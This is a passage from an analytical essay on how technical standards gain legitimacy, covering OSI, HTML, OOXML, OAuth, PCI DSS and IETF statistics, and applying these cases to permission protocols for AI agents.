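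Governments tried to promote OSI by requiring it in their own purchases. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered that all computers bought by federal agencies after August 1990 use OSI. In 1991 Louis Pouzin, the French engineer who had designed the separate-packet method, observed that official policies always recommended OSI, but that buyers found it quicker to connect their machines with TCP products. According to Bucknall and colleagues, many of the ISO committees writing OSI were by then coordinating their work by email that ran on TCP/IP.

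The US government backed both sides of this contest, though engineers often describe it as working code beating the state. Defence agencies paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting its network's older protocol, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. That order worked because ARPA paid for the network and TCP/IP was ready, whereas the Commerce Department's order promoted products that were late and expensive.

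People who were there still disagree about what mattered most. Russell stresses ISO's procedure and also price, since anyone could implement TCP/IP for free, while ISO sold its standards on paper, one copy at a time. Chiappa (2013), replying to the article in a post to an internet history mailing list, thinks Russell gives procedure too much weight, because TCP/IP already had users and people join a network to reach other people. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022), an article in the Business History Review, adds the role of start-ups. It attributes the success of firms such as 3Com and Cisco to demand from large organisations that wanted to connect their computers immediately and would pay whoever could do it. These explanations are compatible, and one case cannot show how much each contributed.

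OSI lost to the internet protocols, but it did better by the usual tests of input legitimacy. Andrew Sullivan, summarising Russell's later book in an exchange on the same mailing list, says that OSI had to reconcile many countries and companies, while the internet's designers had to satisfy one customer, the US Defense Department. Dave Crocker, who took part in the early internet work, disputes part of this in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (2026). He remembers that although the money came from one source, there was no single decision-maker, and the engineers had to win agreement from one another every day. In his account, OSI needed unanimity and so included everything any participant wanted, whereas the internet engineers could go ahead over a minority's objections and kept only what most of them wanted.

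TCP/IP's legitimacy in 1990 therefore came mainly from output, since it worked and was free. Engineers demanded fair procedure in 1992, when the internet's senior technical board proposed using an OSI protocol to fix a shortage of addresses. Hundreds protested at a meeting that July and then removed their leaders. Russell presents this as prejudice against anything from OSI. Crocker (2013), who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls that a gross mischaracterisation. He thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of winning the comparison then under way, and says the engineers were angry because the board chose before it was finished. If he is right, the revolt was about throughput legitimacy, and the engineers would have objected to any choice made that way.

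### HTML leaves the W3C and stays away

In 1998 the W3C decided to stop extending HTML, the format used to write web pages, and to rebuild it on XML, a stricter format, under the name XHTML. A browser that reads a page as XML must stop at the first mistake, such as a missing closing tag, and show an error message. Most web pages contained such mistakes, and browsers had always displayed them anyway by inferring what the author meant. The next version, XHTML 2, also dropped compatibility with existing pages.

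At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML so that websites could behave more like applications. Participants voted against the proposal in a straw poll, and the W3C declined to put resources into it. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera announced their own group, the WHATWG. Anyone could join its mailing list, but one editor, Ian Hickson, decided what went into the text. He documented how browsers already handled broken pages, in enough detail that a new browser could do the same.

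In October 2006 the W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, conceded that the attempt to move everybody to XML at once "didn't work". The W3C set up a new HTML group in 2007, adopted the WHATWG's text as its starting point and let the XHTML 2 group lapse at the end of 2009. For some years the two organisations published diverging versions of HTML. In May 2019 they signed an agreement that leaves the WHATWG in charge of the only current text, while the W3C takes part in the work and endorses snapshots of the text.

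The browser makers won because the W3C relied on them to implement its standards, while they could ship features without its approval. In 2004 they also had a good claim to output legitimacy, which rests on results, since moving to XHTML 2 would have meant millions of authors rewriting pages that already worked. Their claim to input legitimacy, which rests on participation, is weaker. Anyone may propose a change to the WHATWG's text, but a new feature needs support from companies that will build it, and since 2017 a steering group of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla has overseen the organisation.

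The W3C's new HTML group, which included the browser makers, adopted a principle for conflicts of interest. It put users before page authors, authors before browser makers, and browser makers before the people who write specifications. This is close to what Werle and Iversen mean by widening a committee's frame, and it has a weakness they leave unresolved, which is that the browser makers decide what users need.

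### Microsoft's document format at ISO

The choice of file format matters to a government that has to open its own documents 30 years later. In 2005 Massachusetts announced that state agencies would have to save documents in open formats. Its list included OpenDocument, the format of several free office programs, but not Microsoft's own format. ISO approved OpenDocument in 2006. Microsoft had won most of the world's office software users without a standards body's approval, but it needed that approval to keep its government customers.

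Microsoft took its format, Office Open XML (OOXML), to Ecma, an industry association in Geneva, which approved it in December 2006. Ecma then sent the text, about 6,000 pages, to ISO on a fast track meant for mature specifications. National standards bodies had five months to study it. To pass, OOXML needed two-thirds of the votes of the countries participating in the responsible committee, and no more than a quarter of all national votes could be against it. In the ballot that closed in September 2007, it got 53% of the committee countries' votes, and 26% of all national votes were against it, so it failed both tests.

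The way some countries decided their votes caused more trouble than the result did. About twenty companies, most of them Microsoft partners, joined Sweden's national committee shortly before it voted yes. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support in return, and said this broke company policy. The Swedish institute annulled the vote for a different reason, which was that one company had voted twice, and Sweden abstained.

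In February 2008 delegates met in Geneva for five days to review about a thousand changes that Ecma had proposed in response to national comments. They discussed a minority of the changes and settled the rest in a single written ballot. Countries then had a month to reconsider their votes. This time 75% of the participating members approved, and 14% of all votes were negative. Norway's institute voted yes although most of its technical committee wanted to vote no, and the committee's chairman protested to ISO. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. ISO and its sister organisation, the IEC, rejected the appeals in August and published the standard in November.

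Microsoft could say, mostly correctly, that it had followed the rules. But the rules were based on the assumption that a national committee represents its country. A company with partners in dozens of countries can join dozens of committees, and ISO then counts its influence as the agreement of many independent members. OOXML received formal approval but much less legitimacy in the sense of belief, at least among people who had followed the votes.

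The result for users was mixed. Competitors gained a public description of files they once had to decipher. The national bodies had also insisted on a "strict" version of the standard, with old features confined to a "transitional" one, but Office 2010 could save files only in the transitional version. Alex Brown, who had chaired the Geneva meeting, publicly accused Microsoft of failing to meet the standard it had worked to get. Office could not save strict files until its 2013 edition, five years after the vote.

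### OAuth goes to the IETF

In 2007 a few web developers, several of them working on a shared login system called OpenID, started a mailing list to agree on one way of giving programs access to accounts. People from Google and AOL soon joined. According to the IETF's later draft of the specification, this "small community of web developers" settled version 1.0 of the standard, called OAuth, in October 2007. Nobody had appointed the group, but sites adopted OAuth because the alternative was to ask users for their passwords.

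Eran Hammer-Lahav (later Eran Hammer), who became OAuth's editor, explained in IETF Journal's *Bringing OAuth to the IETF* (2009) why the community then went to a standards body, even though it could have done without one. He said OAuth was still more a guide to good practice than a standard, and programs written by different people often failed to work together. Mark Nottingham, who chaired the IETF's work on HTTP, had told him that OAuth's design fitted badly with that protocol. Two or three people from two companies had carried out the only security review. The need for a better one was clear by then, because in spring 2009 developers had found a flaw that let an attacker get into an account by tricking its owner into completing an approval the attacker had started. The community issued a revised version that June.

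Version 1.0 was also hard for developers to use. A program had to sign each request with a secret key, and a small error in the signature made the request fail. In late 2009 several companies drafted a simpler variant, OAuth WRAP, that dropped the signatures and relied on the encrypted connection to protect the token. David Recordon of Facebook publicly backed it and hoped the IETF would build it into the next version, and the IETF took that direction. Facebook put an early draft of OAuth 2.0 into its products in 2010, two years before the specification was finished, much as firms in Farrell and Saloner's model combine negotiating with shipping.

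Hammer resigned as lead editor in June 2012, took his name off the text and published his reasons in July. The news report *OAuth 2.0* (2012) quotes him as writing that the new version was "more complex, less interoperable, less useful, more incomplete, and most importantly, less secure" than the old one. In extracts forwarded by Carvalho (2012) in *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell*, his complaint about security was that the protocol no longer had any cryptography of its own, so anyone who copied a token could use it if the encrypted connection failed.

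He attributed this to a change in the working group's membership. Many web developers took part at first, but they drifted away after the first year, along with everyone else from the 1.0 community. Most of those who remained came from companies that sold software to large organisations. They asked for options to suit their customers, and the group resolved disagreements by leaving the disputed points undecided.

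Hannes Tschofenig, one of the group's chairs, was unimpressed. In *Re: Oauth blog post*, Tschofenig (2012) wrote that the group had disagreed with its editor about design, particularly about one security decision, but that this was not uncommon. He added that most of the outrage came from people who had never taken part. When another subscriber raised Hammer's point about who still participated in the group, Tschofenig replied that anyone may participate, including companies that make enterprise software, and asked whether open participation was wrong. Someone responded in the same thread by asking whether corporate domination of "open" standards was all right.

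Others questioned whether the enterprise influence had done any harm. A reply published by IBM (2012) agreed that OAuth 2.0 took the enterprise approach but defended it, arguing that customers wanted flexibility and that the market would decide. Forrester's *Identity Protocol Gut Check* (2012) rejected the division between web and enterprise. On complexity, Tschofenig argued in another message in the thread that web developers should use a ready-made library and never need to read the specification.

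Hammer was plainly right that the specification is incomplete. Dark Reading's *The Road To Hell Is Authenticated By Facebook* quotes the passage of the specification that leaves some required parts undefined, to be filled in by later documents. A company of Google's size can manage with an incomplete specification, because developers will write whatever code its services require. But a small hotel whose booking system differs slightly from everyone else's has to hope that somebody will support it.

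His record on security is more mixed. The same Dark Reading article describes an attack in which Egor Homakov combined OAuth 2.0 with a browser bug to get into accounts linked to Facebook, and other attacks followed. Many of them exploited careless handling of the address to which the browser returns, and signatures on later requests would not have prevented them. But the security guidance that the IETF published in January 2025 recommends binding a token to the program that received it, so that a thief cannot use it. One method it names has the program sign a proof with each request, which brings back, as a recommendation, part of what the group had removed more than 12 years earlier.

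Hammer's most accurate forecast was about OAuth 2.0's authority. In the extract tramp posted in *OAuth 2.0 Standard Editor Quits, Takes Name Off Spec*, he predicts that the protocol, which he had just disowned, will spread widely "given the lack of alternatives". Developers already had to use OAuth 2.0 for a growing share of Google's services. It reached agents in March 2025, when MCP adopted it for access to restricted tools. Bucknall and colleagues report that many people running MCP servers lacked the expertise to set up one OAuth extension, which lets new programs register automatically. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in this extension at 96.6% of the servers they tested. Tschofenig's advice to rely on a library is sound, but someone still has to configure the library.

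The IETF's procedure met most of the tests of throughput legitimacy. The drafts and arguments were public, and a chair answered the objections. The procedure was weakest on input legitimacy, because the web developers had the right to keep participating but no employer was paying them to do so.

### The card industry's security rules

A hotel that takes cards has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). For example, it may store a guest's card number if it protects the number properly, but it may not keep the three-digit security code once the payment has gone through. The card companies used to have separate security programmes, which they merged into one text in December 2004. In 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded a council to maintain it. The contest was with merchants who would have preferred to spend the money on something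 else, since there was no rival standard.

The council writes the rules and leaves enforcement to the card companies. Visa, for example, has a contract with the bank that processes the hotel's payments, and the bank has one with the hotel. After a breach, Visa charges the bank, and the bank recovers the money from the hotel. The retailer Genesco sued Visa in 2013 over more than $13 million that Visa had collected in this way after hackers broke into Genesco's systems. A merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year usually needs an outside assessment every year, while a small hotel fills in a questionnaire about itself.

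Contracts of this sort can change behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues mention that for years websites used HTTPS mainly for financial transactions, where card-industry rules required it. This suggests that the rules had an effect, though shops also had their own reasons to encrypt card numbers first. Companies bound by such contracts do not always comply all year. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported that only 27.9% of the organisations in its data for 2019 met every requirement at an interim check.

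Merchants can pay to join the council as participating organisations, which lets them comment on drafts and elect advisers, but the card companies make the decisions. The companies' claim to legitimacy therefore rests on how well the standard works, and they also control much of the evidence about that. Heartland, a payment processor, passed an assessment in 2008 and in January 2009 announced one of the largest thefts of card data up to that time. Visa removed it from the list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. A breach cannot show that the rules are inadequate if every breach is taken as proof that the victim broke them.

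### What a history can prove

Each of these stories raises the question of whether the better standard won. This is hard to answer even for the keyboard, a simple device that people have tested for decades.

Paul David made the case against QWERTY in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The keyboard's makers arranged the letters in the 1870s, partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists then learned the layout that employers had, which gave employers a reason to keep buying it. Hardly anyone switched to the layout August Dvorak patented in 1936, although US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which David cited, found that employers could recover the cost of retraining typists on it within ten days of full-time work.

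In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the experiments and found that the Navy had measured the retrained typists and the comparison group differently, which favoured the new layout. Dvorak, who held the patent, had been the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the war. In a more careful test for the US government in 1956, ten typists needed about a month on Dvorak's keyboard to recover their old speed. When they trained further alongside QWERTY typists, the QWERTY typists improved more. Later studies found that Dvorak's keyboard had an advantage of a few per cent at most.

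This discredits the evidence that QWERTY is much worse. David's defenders answer that his real subject was how an early lead tips a market, and that this does not depend on Dvorak's keyboard. Their reasoning is fair, but it leaves the theory without its most famous example. To show that an inferior standard won, a historian needs a better alternative that was available at the time, a gain larger than the cost of switching, and a reason why the people who stood to gain did not switch together. Typing at least has an agreed measure, words per minute. Other standards are harder to compare. Nobody ever ran OSI on a network as large as the internet, and the hotel and the traveller would not agree on what to measure in a permission protocol.

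The choice of cases also skews these histories, because historians write about contests that were bitter or changed an industry. OOXML is famous because four countries appealed, and OAuth's working group made the news because its editor left in anger. ISO and the IETF have published thousands of other documents with little controversy, and many drafts were abandoned. Anyone who learned about committees only from the famous cases would overestimate how often scandals occur and could not work out the actual rate.

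The history also depends on whom the historian asks. Russell first wrote about the contest with OSI in *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006). He drew on research into the internet's pioneers, who remembered OSI as what they did not want to become, and he presented it that way. Veterans of OSI then wrote to him, including John Day, who had worked on both sides and told him he had missed much of the story. The later article, based partly on interviews with people from the OSI side, is more sympathetic to them.

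A single history can refute a general claim. OSI's failure counts against the claim that government backing is enough to establish a standard, and the W3C's loss of HTML counts just as much against the claim that a respected standards body keeps its authority. Neither case shows how likely such an outcome is, but a company or regulator planning for agent permissions should at least not rule it out.

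### Which features carry over to agents

Agent makers today have some of the power that browser makers had in 2004. A few companies produce most of the agents people use, and they could leave a standards body that ignored them and continue the work elsewhere. But they have less power over the businesses their agents deal with. Website owners wanted every browser to show their pages, so browser makers hardly had to negotiate with them. A hotel may prefer to turn agents away, so agent makers need its cooperation as well as agreement among themselves.

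Free documents and working software help an agent protocol for the same reasons they helped TCP/IP, but the funding and pace are different. TCP/IP grew up on public money, while Bucknall and colleagues find that almost all the agent protocols in use depend on corporate money. They also note that MCP had more than 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after its launch, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach that many machines. The engineers who revolted in 1992 had years of experience with their leaders, and their network was still small. People who dislike a decision about agents may learn of it after most of the industry has built it in. TCP/IP also left most questions of permission to the programs that use it, but a permission protocol has to address those questions directly because they are almost all it covers.

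If governments require open standards when they buy agents, vendors will have the same motive to seek formal approval that Microsoft had for its document format, and they will be able to fill national committees with supporters as easily as in 2007. Errors in agent permissions are harder to undo than errors in documents, however. A clerk can convert a file that opens badly, but a traveller whose spending limit is lost between two systems will already have paid by the time anyone notices.

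Card companies can use their existing contracts with banks to set rules for agents. An agent that books the hotel room in Lisbon will probably pay by card, so Visa could require the hotel's bank to accept agent payments only with proof of the traveller's approval. But card companies don't control an agent's access to the traveller's email or calendar, and nobody can issue fines for breaking the rules there.

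OAuth is the closest precedent because agents use the same protocol, including its tokens and consent screens, and because large vendors again have the staff to take part in years of drafting. The programs that use OAuth have changed more than the protocol has. In 2012 a client was typically an application whose developer had registered it with the site in advance and knew which permissions its features required. An agent may connect to a server for the first time in the middle of a task, and may request access before determining how it will use it.

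## Statistical studies of the IETF

The IETF archives its drafts, minutes and mailing lists in public, including drafts that failed and emails from people who lost the argument. Researchers can therefore count the ordinary cases that histories of famous contests leave out. They have studied how long standards take, whose proposals succeed and which standards come into use. One economist has used the records to test whether commercial rivalry slows a committee down.

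### From draft to standard

Suppose an engineer at a small hotel-software company wants every access token to have a field for a spending limit. At the IETF she would go through these steps:

1. She writes an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may post without paying a fee. It expires after six months unless she posts a revision.
2. She asks a working group whose charter covers the subject to adopt the draft. If no such group exists, the steering group has to approve a new one.
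3. The working group revises the text on a public mailing list and at the IETF's three meetings a year. She may stay on as an author, but the group now decides what the draft contains.
4. When the group's chair finds rough consensus, the chair announces a last call for comments within the group and sends the draft to the steering group.
5. The steering group issues a second last call, this time to the whole IETF, and its members review the draft. A single member can hold it up with a formal objection until the authors resolve it or the other members override it.
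6. After approval, an editor prepares the text and publishes it as an RFC, the IETF's series of numbered documents. A standards-track RFC carries the IETF's endorsement. Informational and Experimental RFCs do not.

Anyone who thinks a working group's chair misjudged the consensus can appeal, first to the chair, then to the area director who supervises the group, then to the steering group and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) reports that working groups adopt around 20% of drafts, and that about three-quarters of those become RFCs.

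The fourth step depends on the chair's judgement. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it, because somebody always prefers another. Suppose someone objects that a limit of 150 euros is ambiguous when a hotel charges in dollars. The group can add a rule about currencies or explain why the problem is not worth fixing. Either answer lets the chair declare rough consensus, even if the objector remains unhappy. Until the group answers the objection, there is no consensus, even if a hundred people support the draft. Once it has, the chair may go ahead even if the objector recruits a hundred colleagues who repeat the objection without adding anything. A rule like this would have weakened the tactic used in Sweden's vote on OOXML, where companies joined the committee at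 the last moment.

At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal. The hum shows roughly where the room stands and, unlike a show of hands, produces no number that people can quote. Resnick wants chairs to use humming to start a discussion, but admits that many treat it as a vote and that "quite often we are letting the majority win the day".

Rough consensus suits objections that have a technical answer. A hotel chain, for example, might object to a draft because it gives the final approval screen to the agent's maker. Other participants can reply that the design is secure and works well, and the chair may reasonably treat the objection as answered, even though the chain has lost a screen it wanted to keep. Resnick tells chairs to separate real flaws from matters of taste, but a dispute over who gets a right fits neither category.

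### A lottery for choosing leaders

The IETF has no members who could elect its leaders. Since the revolt of 1992, a nominating committee has chosen them. The committee's ten voting members are drawn at random from volunteers, who qualify by taking part in enough recent meetings or, under newer rules, by recent work as a chair or author. The draw uses a published formula and unpredictable public numbers, such as lottery results, so anyone can check it. No more than two of the ten may have the same employer.

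The committee interviews candidates and fills about half the seats on the steering group each year, subject to confirmation by the Internet Architecture Board. The area directors it selects appoint working group chairs. Twenty people who would qualify for the draw can petition to recall a leader, but again no more than two can come from the same employer. A new committee, also drawn by lot, hears the case and can remove the leader by a three-quarters vote.

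A company therefore gets at most two votes even if it sends a hundred volunteers, but it gets none if it sends nobody, and taking part regularly takes time and money. Bucknall and colleagues credit the IETF with formal accountability up to the highest level, but note that people dispute whether this makes the organisation open in practice.

### Do commercial stakes slow a committee down?

Twenty-one people attended the first IETF meeting in 1986. Simcoe (2006) reports in *Delay and de jure standardization* that by 2001 meetings regularly drew more than 2,000 people and standards were taking much longer. Drafts from 1993 that became standards took an average of 490 days to go from first to final version, and those from 2001 took 1,002 days. The slowdown might have come from harder technology, overworked staff, or companies fighting over the outcome.

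In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010, published in the American Economic Review in 2012), Simcoe tried to isolate the last explanation. Unlike in the war of attrition, proposals in his model improve while the committee waits, so some delay is worthwhile, and the firm with the best proposal can offer the others concessions in return for their agreement.

A simplified version with two firms shows how conflict lengthens the wait. Each month, the better of their two drafts gets a quality score that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. That draft is equally likely to come from either firm, and both must accept it. Each point of quality is worth €1 million to each firm, and each month of work costs each firm €200,000. If neither cares whose draft wins, they should accept the first one that scores at least 8. With a draft that scores exactly 8, they have a one-in-five chance of getting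 a higher score the next month, and a higher score would be one point better on average. Waiting another month would therefore gain each firm an average of €200,000, which equals the cost. Agreement takes five months on average.

Suppose the owner of the winning draft earns an extra €3 million and has no way to share it. The other firm may do better by waiting in the hope that its own draft wins, and in equilibrium it refuses anything below 9. Waiting is worth €9 million to it: 9.5 for the expected quality of the eventual standard, plus half of the extra 3, minus 2 for ten months of work. The standard is half a point better on average than before, but the five additional months cost each firm €1 million, so each ends up €500,000 worse off. If the winner could pay the loser in cash, with nothing lost in the transfer, the threshold would return to 8.

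Delay should therefore be longer when firms gain more privately from winning, and shorter when they can make effective concessions. But Resnick considers one common deal harmful: two people drop their objections to each other's proposals, which leaves the flaws in both. The IETF may therefore be discouraging some of the bargains that would speed up its work.

Simcoe measured the conflict with what he calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio. For each draft, he took the email domains that had appeared on the working group's mailing list in the previous year and calculated the percentage ending in .com or .net. This is a crude measure of how close the work was to products that companies wanted to sell. The ratio rose by about 30 percentage points across the IETF between 1993 and 2003.

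He used Informational and Experimental documents as a comparison group, because commercial working groups might also have had harder problems. These documents go through the same procedure as standards, often in the same group, but companies have less reason to fight over them because they carry no endorsement. If slow staff or difficult technology had caused the delays, both kinds of document should have slowed equally. His main comparison covered 773 standards and 393 other documents. Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the standards relative to the others, so a 30-point increase added about eight months.

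The eight months depend on the choice of comparison, however:

| Comparison | Days per percentage point | Over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Standards against unendorsed documents | 7.8 | 234 days |
| The same, within each working group | 5.4 | 162 days |
| The same, corrected for drafts that changed track | 12.3 | 369 days |
| Standards alone | 4.2 | 126 days |

The first figure is higher than the last partly because unendorsed documents came out somewhat faster in the more commercial groups. The third figure accounts for authors who meet resistance and settle for publication without endorsement. One protocol for finding computers on a local network went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before being published as an Informational RFC. Simcoe estimated what authors originally intended by counting words such as "MUST" and "SHALL" in the first version, and this estimate has a wide margin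 of error. All four figures are positive and statistically significant, so commercial conflict probably slowed the IETF down by between four months and a year.

The effect was largest in the upper layers of the internet's design, where companies were still inventing products, and close to zero in some other areas. Permission protocols belong to these upper layers. Standards with university or non-profit authors took about five months longer than the comparison would predict. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade, because someone with a single proposal cannot offer a company support on another proposal. This result weakens when he compares only drafts from the same working group.

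Simcoe doesn't claim the extra months were wasted. In earlier versions of the paper, he found that slower standards received more citations. This might mean that arguing improved them, or only that people argue longer about important standards.

### Standards kept getting slower

*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median time from first draft to publication as an RFC rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020.

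Simcoe's estimate cannot explain most of this increase. More than 80% of participants already came from the private sector in 2001, so at his estimated rate, even a rise to 100% would add at most 156 of the 701 days. He found that the effect of each percentage point grew during the period he studied, but it would have had to more than quadruple to explain the whole increase.

The median page count barely changed, so longer documents don't explain the delay either. RFCs did cite more earlier documents and contain more formal requirements, but neither trend correlated strongly with the time they took. They also went through more revisions, and their authors talked to more people. The share of authors who exchanged emails with more than 25 people in a year rose from 5.5% in 2000 to almost a quarter in 2015. McQuistin and colleagues think these discussions may account for the delay. A memo published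 by the RFC Editor (2021), in which Christian Huitema traced a random sample of RFCs from 2018, is consistent with that. The average RFC took three years and four months, including two years and ten months in the working group, so faster editing at the end would save little time.

### Whose drafts get read

The engineer with the spending-limit field first has to get people to read her draft. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) measures how much a familiar name helps. Between 2000 and 2003, the IETF's clerical staff typed an email announcement for every new draft. When they were busy, usually just before a meeting, they replaced some authors' names with "et al". The draft's front page still listed every author, so readers could easily look up the missing names.

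Simcoe and Waguespack compared drafts with and without a past, present or future working group chair among their authors. For drafts that individuals submitted on their own initiative, a chair's involvement raised the chance of publication by 10 percentage points, from a base rate of 5.5%, when all names were visible. When the announcement omitted the chair's name, the advantage shrank by 6.6 points, to 3.4. Drafts from the pre-meeting rush might have been worse anyway, so they subtracted the drop that occurred when staff omitted the names of ordinary authors. About two-thirds of the chairs' advantage thus came from readers seeing the name. The final version of the paper, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), puts the share at up to three-quarters.

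A chair's name seems to help a draft by attracting attention. Drafts whose announcements omitted a chair's name were mentioned on fewer mailing lists. Omitting the name made no difference for drafts that working groups had already adopted, presumably because the groups were going to read them anyway.

The result rests on only 127 drafts with a chair's name missing. Simcoe and Waguespack also cannot tell whether readers responded to rank or to a record of good work. When they controlled for the number of RFCs each author had already published, the effect was associated with that number and no longer with the chair's title. They also checked whether chairs were held to a lower standard, in which case their published RFCs should have been worse. Other RFCs cited the chairs' RFCs more often than those by other authors, patents cited both about equally, and the evidence from academic journals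 was unclear. They tentatively conclude that a known name is a useful guide to quality. Choosing drafts by name may be efficient for readers who face 80 new or revised drafts a week, but it doesn't help newcomers whose good drafts go unread.

### How concentrated the work is

Khare and colleagues measured influence across the whole IETF, using emails from 2000 to 2019. They connected two people whenever one replied to the other on a public list, and calculated how often each person lay on the shortest path between two others. The tenth of participants who scored highest on this measure sent almost 44% of the emails. From 2010 to 2019, they also wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts.

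Whether that is a lot depends on who the other nine-tenths are. Around 80% of participants had exchanged messages with fewer than 15 people, and many of them probably came with one question or comment. The network has also become less dependent on its most influential participants. Removing the top 5% would have cut the largest connected group by more than half in 2000–2004, but the same reduction would have required removing about 15% in 2015–2019.

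A growing share of RFC authors work for a few companies, though newcomers still get published. McQuistin and colleagues found that the ten most common affiliations accounted for 25.6% of RFC authors in 2001 and 35.4% in 2020, when Cisco alone had about 12%. Over the same period, North America's share of authors fell from 75% to 44%, while Europe's rose from 17% to 40% and Asia's from 6% to 14%. Africa and South America each supplied about 0.5%. In a typical recent year, about 30% of authors had never published an RFC before.

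Drafts with influential authors are also more likely to be adopted. Khare and colleagues modelled which of 11,632 drafts working groups adopted. The odds of adoption rose by about 18% for each standard deviation increase in how well connected a draft's most influential author was, other things being equal. The odds were also higher for drafts with an author from Cisco, AT&T or Juniper. Their best model, which included the text of emails about the drafts, ranked an adopted draft above a rejected one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the outcome is far from settled in advance. The correlation does not show that connections cause adoption, because good engineers tend both to write good drafts and to have many correspondents. The experiment with omitted names is better evidence that recognition has an effect of its own.

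Chairs are part of the same core. In the year before their first appointment, 87.5% belonged to the most influential fifth on the mailing lists. Barnes, Karan and colleagues found in *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* that participants who exchanged messages with chairs tended to communicate more in later years. A welcoming chair may keep newcomers involved, but people who already planned to stay may also be more likely to write to chairs.

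All these figures come from mailing lists, but some of the work has moved elsewhere. When McQuistin and colleagues collected their data, 17 of the 122 active working groups listed a repository on GitHub, a site for shared software projects, and at least one group had largely replaced email discussion with it. The archives also don't record what people agree over dinner, which ethnographers of the IETF are better placed to observe.

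### Which RFCs come into use

Many RFCs are never widely used. To find out what distinguishes the successful ones, McQuistin and colleagues started with 251 RFCs that an earlier team had labelled as successes or failures. They had full records of the drafting process for 155 of them. Their best model achieved an F1 score of 0.822 out of a maximum of 1. This score combines the share of successes the model finds with the share of its predicted successes that are correct. RFCs that built on existing work and clearly stated what they required and where they applied tended to do better.

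This finding supports the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues to extend OAuth rather than design a new permission protocol. But 155 documents is a small sample, and an extension is easier to adopt because its users have already installed the protocol it extends. The finding also concerns only adoption, not whether a standard deserves to be followed.

The traveller and the owner of a small hotel are largely missing from these data. Researchers can count an engineer's objection, the replies to it and the days until the group moved on, but someone who never wrote to a mailing list leaves no record. Their silence might mean that they are content, that they have never heard of the IETF, or that they object and see no point in saying so. Deployment figures don't show whether they accept a standard, because software vendors decide whether to deploy it. Researchers can learn a good deal about throughput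 legitimacy from the statistics, and something about who has input. To find out whether outsiders accept a rule, they would have to ask them, preferably after explaining what the rule does.

### Permission rules with winners and losers

From the start, most participants in a working group on agent permissions would be employed by companies with products to protect, as most IETF participants were by the end of the 1990s. At the median pace of 2020, a draft posted in December 2026 would become an RFC in early 2030. MCP came into wide use in less than half that time. Hotels and agent makers will not wait three years to decide whose approval screen counts, and most will have built an answer into their software before the working group agrees on one.

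The delay should be shorter for choices where nobody gains much from having their preferred option adopted. The format of a spending limit is probably one of them, and a group could finish it sooner if its charter excluded the question of who controls approval. For the contested rules, the IETF could publish rival designs as Experimental RFCs and let companies try them. Simcoe found no sign that commercial participation slowed unendorsed documents, but that is because nobody has to treat them as the standard. The dispute would resume once someone asked the IETF to endorse one of the designs.

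Concessions could shorten the time it takes to reach agreement. For example, a hotel might keep the final approval screen if it agreed to display the traveller's limit exactly as her agent sent it. Companies with many interests at the IETF can more easily make such deals. A consumer group that comes only to defend the traveller has little to offer in return, much like the university authors in Simcoe's study.

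An outside deadline, perhaps from a regulator or a large buyer, speeds up agreement by making delay more expensive. In the two-firm example, raising the cost of waiting from €200,000 to €500,000 a month cuts the average delay from ten months back to five. It also leaves each firm €1 million worse off and makes the standard half a point worse on average, so the deadline is worthwhile only if people outside the committee gain enough from having a rule sooner. The deadline must also make delay more expensive for the firm that is holding out. An agent maker whose own approval screen is already on millions of phones, for example, loses very little in a month without agreement.

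## Case studies of decisions at the W3C and IETF

In the models of delay, every firm wants a standard, and firms disagree only about whose to adopt. But some companies in a working group may prefer no standard, because the proposed rule would stop them from doing something profitable. Counting emails and months can't show whether a participant wants to improve the text or prevent a standard. Participants and interviewers have described two W3C disputes in enough detail to show the difference, and an anthropologist spent three years at the IETF observing how engineers respond to outsiders who object.

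### How the W3C decides

Unlike the IETF, the W3C is a membership organization. Most of its several hundred members are companies, but universities and campaign groups belong too. Members pay annual fees, and each appoints one representative to an advisory committee. Under the W3C's process document (W3C, 2023), the staff, known as the Team, look for signs of interest in new work, often by holding a workshop, and draft a charter for a working group. The members review the charter, and the group starts if enough of them support spending resources on it.

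If the engineer with the spending-limit field took her idea to the W3C instead of the IETF, her employer would have to pay to join, unless a working group admitted her as an "invited expert" without a fee. She could also comment on the public drafts without joining. The group must seek "wide review" from people outside it, including specialists in accessibility, privacy and security, and show that independent programs can implement the specification. Under rules in force since August 2025, W3C members then review the candidate text directly, with one stage fewer than before (W3C, 2025). If it passes, the W3C publishes it as a Recommendation, its name for a finished standard.

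Anyone who thinks a W3C decision is wrong can file a formal objection. For most of the W3C's history, its Director, the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, had the final word on these objections. Since 2023, a Council drawn from the Advisory Board, the Technical Architecture Group and the Team has ruled on them instead. W3C members elect the Board and most of the Architecture Group. Before a Council meets, the Team has 90 days to investigate and mediate. According to the W3C's guide, the Team must publish every objection about a public document, even if the objector has withdrawn it.

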